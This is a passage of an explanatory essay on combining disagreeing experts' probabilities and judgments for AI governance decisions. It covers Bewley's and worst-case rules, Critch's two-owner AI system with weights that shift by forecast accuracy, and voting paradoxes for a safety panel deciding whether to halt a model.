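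The worst-case rule doesn't always favor refusing. Suppose the system would protect hospitals from a cyberattack that would cause a loss of 10 and is otherwise 10% to 60% likely. Refusing then scores −6 at worst, and the group launches. The rule's recommendation depends on whether the panel examined the dangers of waiting as carefully as those of launching.

A group can also decide by taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. In the original example, it launches if the worst case gets less than about 43% of the weight, which is the same as giving the second expert that weight in a linear pool. Reporting a range therefore leaves the choice of weights to whoever acts on it.

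### Who sets the default

When Bewley's rule gives no ranking, the usual assumption is that the group keeps doing what it was doing. If the system hasn't launched, the group doesn't launch it, because one expert's probability counts against launching. If the system is already running, and the experts, values and stakes are the same, the group leaves it running, because the other expert's probability counts against withdrawing it.

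A range of probabilities overturns a default of refusal only if every probability in it is below 20%, and a default of running the system only if every one is above 20%. A range that spans 20% therefore blocks a launch if the regulator licenses systems before release, but allows it if the regulator must prove danger before it can act. A company that expects a wide range also has a reason to launch before the panel reports.

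Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Bewley's rule doesn't resolve it, since it only tells a government to keep doing what it is already doing. A better way to choose the default is to compare how easily each mistake could be undone. A committee can end a delay at its next meeting, but developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). That supports refusing such a release by default, although people whom the system would have helped in the meantime still go without that help.

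### What unanimity requires of a range

Mongin's impossibility theorem assumes that everyone has exactly one probability for each event. Allowing ranges of probabilities only partly avoids the impossibility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) restates two theorems that Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon proved in 2016 about members and groups that follow Bewley's rule.

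The first theorem assumes that, for each member, there are two outcomes between which only that member has a preference. The group then satisfies the Pareto principle exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and every probability in the group's set also belongs to the set of each member with nonzero weight. If no probability belongs to every member's set, the group has to give at least one member zero weight.

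In the launch vote, Director 1 put the chance of a transformed society at 90% and Director 2 put it at 10%, so the company could give weight to only one of them. Suppose instead that Director 1 considers anything from 40% to 90% possible, and Director 2 anything from 10% to 60%. The company can now give weight to both, as long as all its probabilities are between 40% and 60%, where the two ranges overlap. Director 1 still favors launching at every probability in her range, but Director 2 no longer does, so their spurious agreement is gone.

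Overlap between the members' ranges of probabilities protects the group in general because anyone who favors an option under all her own probabilities also favors it under the shared ones. If every member favors an option in this way, any weighted sum of their expected utilities at a shared probability is also higher for that option.

In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) shows how fragile this escape is. In Nakamura's model, people can find some probabilities more plausible than others, so a far-fetched one blocks an option only if the loss under it is large. The group must still ignore somebody unless there is a probability that every member considers most plausible. If both directors took everything from 10% to 90% seriously, but one found only 50% most plausible and the other only 51%, the company could not give weight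 to both directors' preferences. Another drawback of this wide class of preferences is that a group can rate A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, without rating A at least as good as C.

The second theorem of 2016 weakens the Pareto principle so that it applies only when the members rank the relevant outcomes the same way. The group must still add up its members' utilities, but its probabilities can be any set of weighted averages of theirs. It could therefore ignore most of what its members think, for example by adopting 5% alone when its experts estimate 5% and 40%.

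### When the members suspend judgment

Under the ordinary Pareto principle, if everyone rates one option at least as good as another, the group must too. Kurata and Nakamura think groups should also follow a dual principle. If nobody rates the first option at least as good as the second, whether because they prefer the second or because they can't decide, the group must not do so either.

At full strength, this leads to a worse impossibility than the original. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform that will bring Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one outcome, and the reverse in the other. Both think the chance of the first outcome is somewhere between 20% and 80%. The reform is better for Ann if the chance is 80% and better for Bob if it is 20%, so neither can rule out being better off with it. Neither therefore rates the status quo at least as good as the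 reform, and by the dual principle the group can't either. But the reform's total is −40 in both outcomes, so a group that adds their utilities equally must prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the group must give all the weight to one person unless the people it gives weight to share one exact probability, not just a range.

They then restrict the principle, as Danan and colleagues did, to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. Under this restriction, whichever probability one picks from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those probabilities.

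Suppose one expert on the safeguards thinks the chance of failure is between 5% and 25%, and another thinks it is between 15% and 40%. The group's set must include everything from 15% to 25%, because if you pick the same probability from both ranges, the average is that probability. The break-even risk of 20% falls inside both experts' ranges and the group's set, so neither the experts nor the group can rank launching against refusing. A single pooled number would always produce a ranking or a tie, so it is ruled out.

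If the experts' ranges were 5% to 10% and 30% to 40%, however, any single number from 10% to 30% would satisfy the principle. A single number can also satisfy it when each expert reports one exact probability, since there is only one combination to respect. The theorem forbids a group to be surer than members who are unsure in the same way, so a panel of confident experts can still publish one average.

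Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a parallel result for people who know the odds but are unsure of their own values. For every combination of the members' possible utilities, the group must include a weighted sum of them among its own possible utilities. So if a director can't decide how bad a disaster would be, the company's deliberations must reflect that doubt.

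A group that has to act can keep its set of probabilities and then apply the worst-case rule to it. The final ranking no longer satisfies the dual principle, because it ranks options on which every member suspended judgment. But with this procedure the group can still see which part of the decision came from its members' beliefs and which came from its own caution.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

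The worst-case rule responds to disagreement when experts' expected returns differ, but it misses disagreement when their expected returns are the same. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chief executive considering a project that returns 10 in good conditions, 0 in neutral ones and −10 in bad ones. One expert is sure that conditions will be neutral. The other thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely and rules out neutral ones. The expected return is 0 for both experts, the same as without the project.

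The experts share the executive's values, so there is no conflict of tastes, but Bommier and colleagues still consider the agreement spurious. They distinguish agreement on an option's expected utility from agreement on the probability of each result. The experts agree on the project's expected utility but not on the probabilities of its results, while for doing nothing they agree on both. A disagreement-averse executive strictly prefers to do nothing.

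In their method, each expert estimates the chance that an option will reach at least a given level, and the executive combines the estimates cautiously before calculating expected utility. For example, the executive might allow each expert a weight between one quarter and three quarters, and use whichever weights give the lowest chance at each level.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Cautious combination |
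|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 0 | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Chance of 10 | 0% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Expected return | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The result is worse than either expert expects, because the executive considers that the first may be right that there is nothing to gain and the second may be right that there is a lot to lose. An executive using the ordinary worst-case rule would calculate each expected utility first, get 0 both times, and be indifferent.

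Disagreement aversion and the Pareto principle are therefore incompatible, even among people with the same values. Bommier and colleagues keep a weaker condition, that the decision-maker should prefer one option to another if every expert thinks it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level. They find that more disagreement aversion always leads to more cautious choices in their model. In models that average expected utilities, more aversion to uncertain odds can have the opposite effect, such as less spending to limit climate change.

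Whether this aversion is reasonable depends on how one interprets the disagreement. If one expert must be right, the project is worth 0 in either case and the Pareto principle looks reasonable. If the disagreement suggests that neither expert understands the project, caution looks better. The second interpretation is tempting for AI, where experts dispute the basic mechanisms of a catastrophe.

The test misses some agreements that rest on opposed beliefs. The two directors who trusted different safeguards each put the chance that both would fail at 9%. They agreed on the probability of each result, so a disagreement-averse company would treat their consensus as genuine and launch.

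### Too wide to use, too narrow to trust

In the 2023 study of AI risk, final forecasts ran from one in a million to 55%. Bewley's rule can't rank any program whose break-even risk falls within that range, and almost every program a government would consider does. The worst-case rule uses 55%, whatever the other 21 participants think. Consulting more people can widen the range but never narrow it. A panel could drop the extreme forecasts, but then it would have to decide whose opinions count, as it would when choosing weights.

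A range can also be misleadingly narrow. When the laboratory and the evaluator each put the danger at 10%, the range contained only that number, although their combined evidence justified 55% or even certainty. A range measures how far people disagree, and people who each lack some of the evidence can still agree closely.

Both decision rules can also lead a group to pass up a certain gain when choices come one after another. Suppose the chance that the safeguards fail is between 5% and 40%. Someone offers the group a ticket that costs 10 and pays 100 if the safeguards fail, and later offers another that costs 70 and pays 100 if they hold. The first loses money on average if the chance of failure is 5%, and the second does if it is 40%, so the group turns down both under either rule. Together the tickets would have cost 80 and paid 100 for certain. A group using any single probability would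 have bought at least one.

New information can make a group that follows the worst-case rule reverse its plan. Suppose an AI system has malfunctioned, and the group knows there is a one in three chance that the cause is bad data. Otherwise the cause is the code or the hardware, and nobody knows how likely each is. One contractor can fix code and hardware, and another can fix data and hardware, at the same price. The first has a two in three chance of success. The second's chance is between one in three and certainty, so the worst-case rule chooses the first.

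A test then reveals whether the hardware is at fault. If it is, either contractor can fix it. If it isn't, the first contractor succeeds only if the cause is the code, which now has a probability between 0 and 2/3. The second succeeds only if the cause is the data, which has a probability between 1/3 and 1. The group now prefers the second contractor and will pay a small enough cancellation fee to switch. Hiring the second contractor at the start would have led to the same repairs without the fee.

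A group that assigns one probability to each cause and updates by conditionalization never does this. A worst-case group can avoid it by choosing a complete plan before the test and sticking to it, but it can only plan for tests it foresees.

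## An AI system that serves two owners with different beliefs

Two owners who disagree about the future could build an AI system that serves them both and keeps their forecasts separate. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how such a system must behave if there is no other design that both owners would prefer. He had in mind two countries that might share a powerful system instead of racing to build one each, though a couple with a household robot faces the same question. He found that the system must shift influence toward whichever owner better predicts its observations.

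### Betting on the color of a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the color.

If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

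A robot that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights that sum to 1, can't follow this policy. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice all of it if her weight is above 2/3. The cake's color makes no difference, whatever the robot believes about it, because the color changes nobody's utility. At a weight of exactly 1/3, the robot could break the tie by color, but Alice's utility would still be at most 20.

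Harsanyi's theorem recommends a fixed weighted sum, but only for people with the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that their own result turns into Harsanyi's when the owners agree about the facts. (This is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, not the Russell of *Groupthink*.)

### How the weights move

Suppose the system makes one observation, o, and then acts. A policy specifies an action a(o) for every possible observation. P₁(o) is the first owner's credence that the system will observe o, and U₁(o, a) is the utility she expects if it observes o and then does a. Before the system starts, her expected utility from the policy is the sum of P₁(o) × U₁(o, a(o)) over all possible observations. The second owner's expected utility has the same form, with his own credences and utilities.

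We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two owners' expected utilities. The owners can let a lottery choose between two policies, so the points fill a convex region. A policy that the owners would not both agree to replace lies on the region's upper right edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. The line's slope gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, for which the policy at that point maximizes the weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities.

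Written out, that sum is the total, over all observations, of

w₁P₁(o)U₁(o, a(o)) + w₂P₂(o)U₂(o, a(o)).

The action after one observation appears only in the term for that observation, so the system can maximize each term separately. Once it has observed o, it therefore acts as if the owners' weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). Rescaled to add up to one, the first owner's new weight is

w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)).

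With a longer series of observations, P₁(o) becomes the probability she gave to the whole series, given what the system did along the way. The system keeps judging what is good for each owner by that owner's updated beliefs.

When a group averages its experts' credences and then updates, the experts' weights change by the same formula, so an expert who forecasts better gains influence over the group's beliefs. In the two-owner system, better forecasts also give an owner more influence over what the system tries to achieve.

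The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so the owners have to bargain over them. A system that serves only one owner also passes the test, with weights of 1 and 0.

Mongin's impossibility theorem still applies. The system respects every preference the owners share, so it can't have one set of beliefs and one set of values. Critch's proof shows that it behaves like someone who thinks a hidden coin decided, before anything else happened, which owner has both the correct beliefs and the correct utilities. Critch calls the coin a fiction, so giving an owner a weight of 75% doesn't mean that anyone has found a 75% chance that the owner's values are correct.

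### A year without an incident

Suppose Nina and Omar own an AI system together and start with equal weights. Nina thinks there is a 90% chance of a year without a serious incident, and Omar thinks there is a 30% chance. If there is no serious incident, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3, so Nina has 75% and Omar 25%. If there is one, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.1 to 0.5 × 0.7, so Nina has 12.5% and Omar 87.5%.

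| | After a quiet year | After an incident | Average weight the owner expects to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 75% | 12.5% | 68.75% |
| Omar | 25% | 87.5% | 68.75% |

Each owner expects their own weight to increase, because each thinks the other is making a bad forecast. The expected weights add up to 137.5%, so the owners can't both be right.

The owners care about their weights only because of what the weights get them. Suppose that at the end of the year the system divides 100 hours of computing time between their projects, and that each doubling of an owner's hours is worth the same to that owner. The division with the highest weighted sum then gives each owner a share of the hours equal to their weight. Nina will get either 75 or 12.5 hours, which by her own forecast is as good as a certain 62.7 hours. Omar will get either 25 or 87.5 hours, which by his own forecast is as good as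 a certain 60.1 hours. Fixed equal weights would give each of them 50 hours whatever happened, so both would prefer the shifting weights.

This is a bet over control of the system, and if the system runs for years, every observation settles another one. If both owners repeat their first-year forecasts and the second year is also quiet, Nina's weight rises to 90%. If Omar instead learns from the first year and gives the second a 60% chance of being quiet, the same outcome raises her weight only to 82%.

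In the long run, the owner with the more accurate forecasts gains control, even if both owners' forecasts are wrong. If neither owner changes their forecast, Nina ends up with almost all the weight when more than about 64% of years are quiet, and Omar does when fewer are.

### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, prove the theorem again and add a small simulation. In it, a program moves around a grid representing a frozen lake with two goals. The first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, with a 20% chance that each move sends the program to the wrong square.

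In the first run, every move succeeded. The program set off toward goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight clean moves in a row, and it turned toward goal 1. On slippery ice, the probability of eight clean moves is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so by then the odds in favor of the first owner had grown about sixfold.

In the second run, the ice was slippery and the program's first move went wrong. The first owner had thought this impossible, so her weight fell to zero and could never recover, and the program went to goal 2. If she had given a slip a 1% chance instead of zero, and the two owners had started with equal weights, she would have kept nearly 5% of the total weight. An owner who gives zero probability to something the system might observe risks losing all her weight.

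Desai and colleagues also estimated what result the losing owner would expect at each position, by running 100 simulations from there under that owner's beliefs. On the solid ice, the second owner would have kept expecting a good result until the program turned, and then a much worse one. On the slippery ice, the first owner would have known after one move that she had lost.

The simulation shows that a program can follow the rule, but not whether people would accept the rule or stick to it, because the simulated owners are only sets of probabilities and goals. In the anonymous reviews that NIPS (2018) published, one reviewer asked for more experiments. Another objected that the program doesn't learn by trial and error, since it gets both owners' models of the lake in advance.

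### Assistants with several users

Critch said in a podcast interview (Filan 2020) that the idea had attracted scattered individuals but no whole research group. AI assistants that work for several people have since become a research topic of their own. But there seems to be no work from 2025 or 2026 on assistants that serve users with different beliefs and shift weight toward the users whose predictions prove more accurate.

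Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, come closest. They describe an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with weights set from outside, subject to rules about authority and privacy. They tested 26 language models on tasks such as handling conflicting instructions from a chief executive and an engineer, and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable. The users have different goals and private information, but their weights don't depend on how well they predict.

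Other recent papers each cover part of the problem. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption that people and AI systems start from the same prior, but it studies how hard it is for them to reach agreement, not how to act while they disagree. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses a person and an AI system that want the same things but choose differently because their beliefs differ, and leaves the case of several agents to future work. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats conflicts between people served by the same system as conflicts of values. It treats strategic reporting as the main difficulty, since people may misstate their preferences to get more influence.

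Shifting weights would also give owners a reason to misstate their beliefs. If Omar reports honestly, Nina does best by reporting about 77% instead of 90%. She gives up a little in the quiet year she expects and keeps much more if there is an incident, which makes the deal as good to her as a guaranteed 64.7 hours instead of 62.7. One of the NIPS reviewers thought the rule solved this problem because an owner gains by supplying a model that predicts well, but Nina's case shows that this isn't quite right.

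### What the losing owner has left

The theorem allows an owner's weight to fall toward zero. In the interview with Filan, Critch said that the losing owner's priority goes "down and down and down", and that he didn't mean the result as advice. He worried that people might sign up for such a system because their mistaken beliefs made it look good, and then suffer badly.

Filan compared the arrangement to the stock market, which also rewards people who predict well and which most people seem to accept. Critch answered that the market concentrates resources among those who predict it best, and that people have protested against this. Filan pointed out that someone who knows little about individual companies can buy the whole market and avoid betting against experts. Omar could do something similar by adopting Nina's forecast for setting the weights. The weights would then never change, but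 he would have to admit that he doesn't trust his own forecast.

The owners could also agree on a minimum. Suppose neither weight may fall below 25%. Nina then values the deal as much as a guaranteed 67.2 hours and Omar as much as a guaranteed 53.9, so both still prefer it to an equal split. The theorem implies that some deal without a minimum would suit both even better. One such deal starts Nina at 56.5% and lets the weights move freely, but it is worth only about half an hour more to her and a little over an hour more to him. That seems little to give up for protection against losing nearly everything, and accepting a minimum fits a third reviewer's remark that people often choose a fair deal over a Pareto-optimal one that favors the other side.

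Omar's position is worse if the incident he fears is a catastrophe that leaves nothing to control. A weight of 87.5% would then be useless to him, so he can only lose from the bet. He should refuse to start with equal weights. If he starts with 75% and Nina with 25%, a quiet year brings them to 50% each.

### Whether the loser has to keep the deal

Critch and Russell recognize that contracts of this kind work only if the owners still uphold them once the bets are settled, and they leave the case of owners who keep some control over the system to future work. Suppose Omar could run a system of his own that would be as good to him as 40 hours. After a quiet year, he would leave instead of accepting 25. If both owners foresee this, Omar can agree to give up at most 10 of his 50 hours after a quiet year.

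There is a good argument for holding Omar to the deal. He would have kept his 87.5% after an incident, so he should accept the loss after a quiet year. The argument is strongest if both owners knew everything relevant when they signed. The theorem assumes something close to this, that each owner knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees. If Nina had private test results that made a quiet year nearly certain, Omar didn't knowingly accept the risk he took, and his consent counts for much less.

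Critch therefore wants owners to share information before they fix the weights, and suggests that an owner could even give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. Once they had shared everything, their forecasts would probably be closer, and they would have less to bet on.

Consent is weaker still when countries make the deal, because a later government and its citizens would bear the loss without having made the forecast. The deal is also hard to enforce, because the owners would need a system that the loser can't switch off or retrain. But the ability to switch off a dangerous system is a safeguard, and Omar, who expects an incident, has the most reason to insist on it.

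### When other people bear the harm

In an example Critch gave Filan, he agrees to record a conversation with software that he wrongly trusts, and a leak exposes his own private conversations and those of his neighbor, who hadn't agreed to any of it.

Suppose Nina wants the system's most dangerous abilities released quickly, and Omar wants to hold them back. After a quiet year, the system gives Nina's wishes three times as much weight as Omar's, and the public bears the risk of a faster release. Her good forecast is some reason to trust her next one, but it isn't evidence that her values are better than Omar's or closer to the public's.

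The bet also gives Omar a reason to welcome an incident, which would raise his weight from 50% to 87.5%. He may be able to affect whether one happens, for instance by how much he spends on monitoring. Insurers generally won't let people insure a stranger's house, partly for this reason.

One fix is to let accuracy change the weights on the owners' forecasts but not the weights on their values. After the quiet year, the system would rely on Nina's forecasts three times as much as Omar's but still give equal weight to what each owner wants. Both owners would have preferred the bet, but their agreement is another case of spurious unanimity. The bet also fails the no-betting criterion. Nina wants it only if the chance of a quiet year is above 77% and Omar only if it is below 45%, so no single probability would make both of them want it.

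The repair may make the owners less willing to share a system. Critch sees this as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and he mainly fears that countries that can't agree on a shared system will race to build separate ones. Outsiders have no reason to want the bet if Nina and Omar would share the system on equal terms anyway, but if the two would otherwise race, the public might be safer with the bet, even though nobody consulted them.

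## A safety panel that votes on reasons or on the verdict

A panel that reviews AI models usually has to explain its decisions. It can vote on the decision itself, or vote on the reasons and let the decision follow from them. The two methods can give opposite results even when all the members agree on how the reasons determine the decision.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla review a new model. Their charter requires them to halt it if and only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate.

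| | Dangerous capability? | Inadequate safeguards? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel keeps the model running if it votes on the verdict and halts it if it votes on the reasons. If it votes on both the reasons and the verdict, it has to publish a report saying that it accepts both reasons for halting the model but will not halt it.

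The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts, where several judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that it can affect any group that has to give reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma. It can also arise gradually. If the panel votes on the capability in March and on the safeguards in June, those votes commit it to a halt that most of its members will oppose in September.

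The panel could also keep the verdict and overturn one of its votes on the reasons. But Ben and Carla reject different reasons, so the votes don't show which one to overturn.

### No even-handed voting rule

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. They considered rules that meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of opinions that the members could consistently hold.
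- Anonymity: the rule treats all the members alike.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, in the same way for every claim.

The theorem also requires the group to accept each claim or its negation, avoid contradicting itself, and accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts. No rule can meet all these requirements for a group of two or more people judging two separate claims and whether both are true.

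The proof is short for a panel of three. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the panel accepts a claim depends only on how many members accept it. If two members accept a claim, the third accepts its negation, and the panel must accept either the claim or its negation, but not both. So the panel either accepts claims with two supporters and rejects claims with one, or does the reverse.

If two supporters are enough for the panel to accept a claim, the table above gives a contradiction. Suppose instead that one is enough and two aren't, and that Ada accepts only the first reason, Ben only the second and Carla neither. The panel accepts both reasons, so it must halt the model, which nobody supports. Its rule must therefore accept claims with no supporters. Now suppose that Ada and Ben accept the first reason and nobody accepts the second. Nobody supports a halt, so the panel halts. But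 it rejects the first reason, which has two supporters, and this is a contradiction because a halt requires both reasons.

Real groups still reach decisions because they give up one of the requirements, and List and Pettit describe several ways to do this. Members might discuss the case until they can be placed in an order where the supporters of each claim are all on one side. If Carla also came to think that the safeguards were adequate, the order would be Ada, Ben, Carla, and every majority would agree with Ben, who is in the middle. But a panel can't count on discussion to produce such an order.

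A group can also drop anonymity and let a chair settle contradictions, or drop systematicity and vote only on the reasons. It might instead accept only what everyone accepts and take no position on the rest. Ada, Ben and Carla don't all agree on anything, so this rule would give them no verdict, and the default would determine whether the model keeps running or stays undeployed.

### From yes and no to probabilities

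Probabilities are easier to combine than yes-or-no answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the three reviewers' answers average 2/3 for the dangerous capability, 2/3 for the inadequate safeguards and 1/3 for both. These probabilities are consistent, because two claims can each be 2/3 likely while the chance that both are true is only 1/3. The contradiction appears when the panel rounds each number to a yes or a no.

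*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) gives a theorem that covers both kinds of opinion. It requires the group's view of each claim to depend only on the members' views of that claim, and the group to respect any implications that all its members are sure of. For the claims in the panel's charter, only a weighted average with the same weights for every claim meets both conditions. This result is related to the theorem that forces linear pooling.

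A weighted average of the members' probabilities can serve as the group's probability, whatever the weights. But if the group's answers must be 0 or 1, an average of conflicting answers falls in between unless one member has all the weight. The same conditions therefore allow equal weights for probabilities but force a dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments. Dietrich and List point out that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, about combining people's rankings of three or more options, fits the same pattern.

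So the panel should ask its members for probabilities. To decide whether to halt, it needs only one threshold, applied to the probability that a halt is warranted. It should not also round the probability of each reason to a yes or no, because then the contradiction comes back.

### Averaging the reasons or averaging the conclusion

Even with probabilities, the panel must decide which ones to average. Suppose the reviewers report the credences below, and each thinks the capability and the state of the safeguards are independent.

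| | Dangerous capability | Inadequate safeguards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Carla | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 63.3% | 63.3% | 33% |

If the panel averages the reviewers' conclusions, it puts the chance that both reasons are true at 33%. If it averages their probabilities for each reason and then multiplies, as the reviewers do individually, it gets 63.3% × 63.3%, or about 40%. If the panel halts any model with a chance above 35%, it would halt this one under the second method but not the first.

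Averaging the conclusions links two claims that every reviewer thinks are unrelated, as it did with the AI catastrophe and the pandemic. If the panel learned that the model has the dangerous capability, the panel's credence that the safeguards are inadequate would fall from 63.3% to 52%.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call the other method premise-based pooling. The group combines its members' probabilities for each basic claim separately, then uses the results to work out the probabilities of all other claims. They argue that this suits claims like "the model is capable and its safeguards are inadequate", because people usually judge such a claim by thinking about its parts. Someone who knows a member's credences in the parts, and how the member thinks the parts are related, learns nothing more from the member's credence in the whole.

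This justification has limits because a reviewer may have evidence about the verdict that did not come from the reasons. For example, Ben might doubt that a halt is warranted because a very similar model ran for a year without an incident. The group would lose that evidence if it looked only at his credences in the two reasons.

The group also has to agree on which claims are basic, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test can identify them. List and Pettit make a similar point about yes-or-no votes, where the same claim may be a premise for one person and a conclusion for another.

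Pooling the probability of each reason doesn't show how the reasons are related. If each has a 63.3% chance of being true, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 26.7% to 63.3%. The 40% figure assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for AI because a more capable model may also be better at getting around its safeguards. If so, the chance that both are true is above 40%, and the panel should ask its members about the connection as well as about the two reasons.

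### When the panel overrules all its members

In the first example, Ada at least wanted to halt the model. With more reasons, the panel can halt a model that none of its members would halt. Suppose the charter also requires a third reason for halting, that outsiders can get access to the model. Ada accepts every reason except the first, Ben every reason except the second and Carla every reason except the third. Each reason passes by two votes to one, so the panel halts the model although all three members would let it run.

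Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives a similar example with three judges and asks when a group that decides by reasons can avoid the problem. With two requirements, majority voting avoids it because any two majorities overlap, so at least one member accepts both reasons and wants to halt. With three requirements, the group can demand more than two thirds of the votes for each. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each reason the group accepts, so at least one member must accept all three.

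That remedy works only for simple charters. Suppose the panel must halt a model if, in any one of three areas, the model has a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards. Ada thinks this is true of biology, Ben of hacking and Carla of automated AI research. Each sees neither problem in the other two areas. All three want to halt the model, but each of the six reasons gets only one vote, so a majority rejects every one and the model runs.

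If the panel accepted a reason as soon as one member did, it could halt a model that neither Ada nor Ben would halt. This would happen if Ada accepted only that the model was capable in biology and Ben accepted only that the biological safeguards were weak.

Nehring proved that changing the voting threshold or giving members different weights does not solve this. He assumed that the group decides each reason separately and that accepting one more reason never turns a yes verdict into a no. If the verdict depends on at least five reasons, and no single reason is necessary or sufficient for it, every such rule will sometimes overrule a unanimous verdict unless it always follows one member. Deciding by reasons therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle even when everyone shares the same goals, whereas Mongin's theorem needs people who differ in both values and beliefs.

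Probabilities don't remove the conflict, as Nehring shows with an example. In a smaller version of it, disaster strikes if failures 1 and 2 both happen or failures 3 and 4 both happen, and two reviewers agree that the four failures are independent.

| | Failures that reviewer 1 puts at 90% | Failures that reviewer 2 puts at 90% | Each reviewer's credence in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 81% |
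| Situation B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 17% |

Each reviewer gives the other two failures 10%. In both situations, every failure therefore gets 90% from one reviewer and 10% from the other. A rule that pools the probabilities for each failure separately and treats the reviewers alike must give the same verdict in A and B. If the panel halts at 50%, that verdict contradicts both reviewers in one of the two situations.

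### Owners and trustees

Nehring thinks that whether a group may overrule its members depends on whose interests are at stake. In his example, two people can invest in a project that returns ten times their money if two independent conditions are met, and nothing otherwise. One person gives the conditions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore thinks the project has a 9% chance of success, slightly too low to be worthwhile. If they average their probabilities for each condition, they get 50% for both and 25% for the project, so the pair invests.

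Nehring thinks there is a strong case for refusing if the money is their own, because both want to. Their disagreement doesn't prove that either is irrational, and people have a right to make their own mistakes. He calls this a situation of shared self-interest.

Now suppose the two are trustees who manage a child's money. Nobody has a right to make mistakes with a child's money, so the trustees' own wishes don't matter, and their opinions matter only as information. If the evidence about one condition is separate from the evidence about the other, their credences about the two conditions contain all the relevant information. It makes no difference that the same person is optimistic about one condition and pessimistic about the other. Nehring concludes that the pair may invest when they share responsibility in this way, even though a single trustee with either person's beliefs should refuse.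 He admits that this looks paradoxical.

A safety panel is more like the trustees, because the public bears most of the risk. Its members' unanimous vote therefore matters only as evidence about the model, though it may be good evidence. Nehring thinks his argument is strongest when each reason rests on separate evidence, though he doesn't limit it to that case. Reviewers of an AI model, however, often judge its capabilities and safeguards from the same tests. Nehring also assumes that the members are fully rational. If they aren't, a reviewer who is wrong about one reason might be more likely to be wrong about another.

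In the three-area case, if the panel gives each of the six reasons a probability of one third, the share of members who accept it, and treats the reasons as independent, the chance that at least one area warrants a halt is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30%. That may be too low, since every reviewer is sure that a halt is warranted, but it would still be enough to halt the model under any reasonably cautious threshold. The majority vote cleared the model, and much of its error came from counting one-in-three support as a "no" on each of the six reasons.

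### Reviewers who accept different risks

So far the reviewers have shared a charter that tells them when to halt. Many expert committees have no such rule, and their members may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) studies committees that advise on questions such as whether to authorize a drug. In his model, members who still disagree after discussion differ in their estimates of the risk, in how much risk they would accept, or in both. He argues that majority voting, which many expert panels use, has significant drawbacks, though he had defended it in an earlier draft, *Scientific expertise, risk assessment, and majority voting* (2016).

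Constructed numbers show one way that a majority can mislead.

| | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 12% | 10% | Halt |
| Ben | 6% | 5% | Halt |
| Carla | 3% | 30% | Continue |
| Average | 7% | 15% | Continue |

The vote goes two to one for halting. But Ada and Ben are only just above their limits and Carla is far below hers, so the average estimate is well under the average limit. If Ada lowered her estimate from 12% to 9%, that would be enough to make the vote two to one for continuing, while the average estimate would still be under the average limit.

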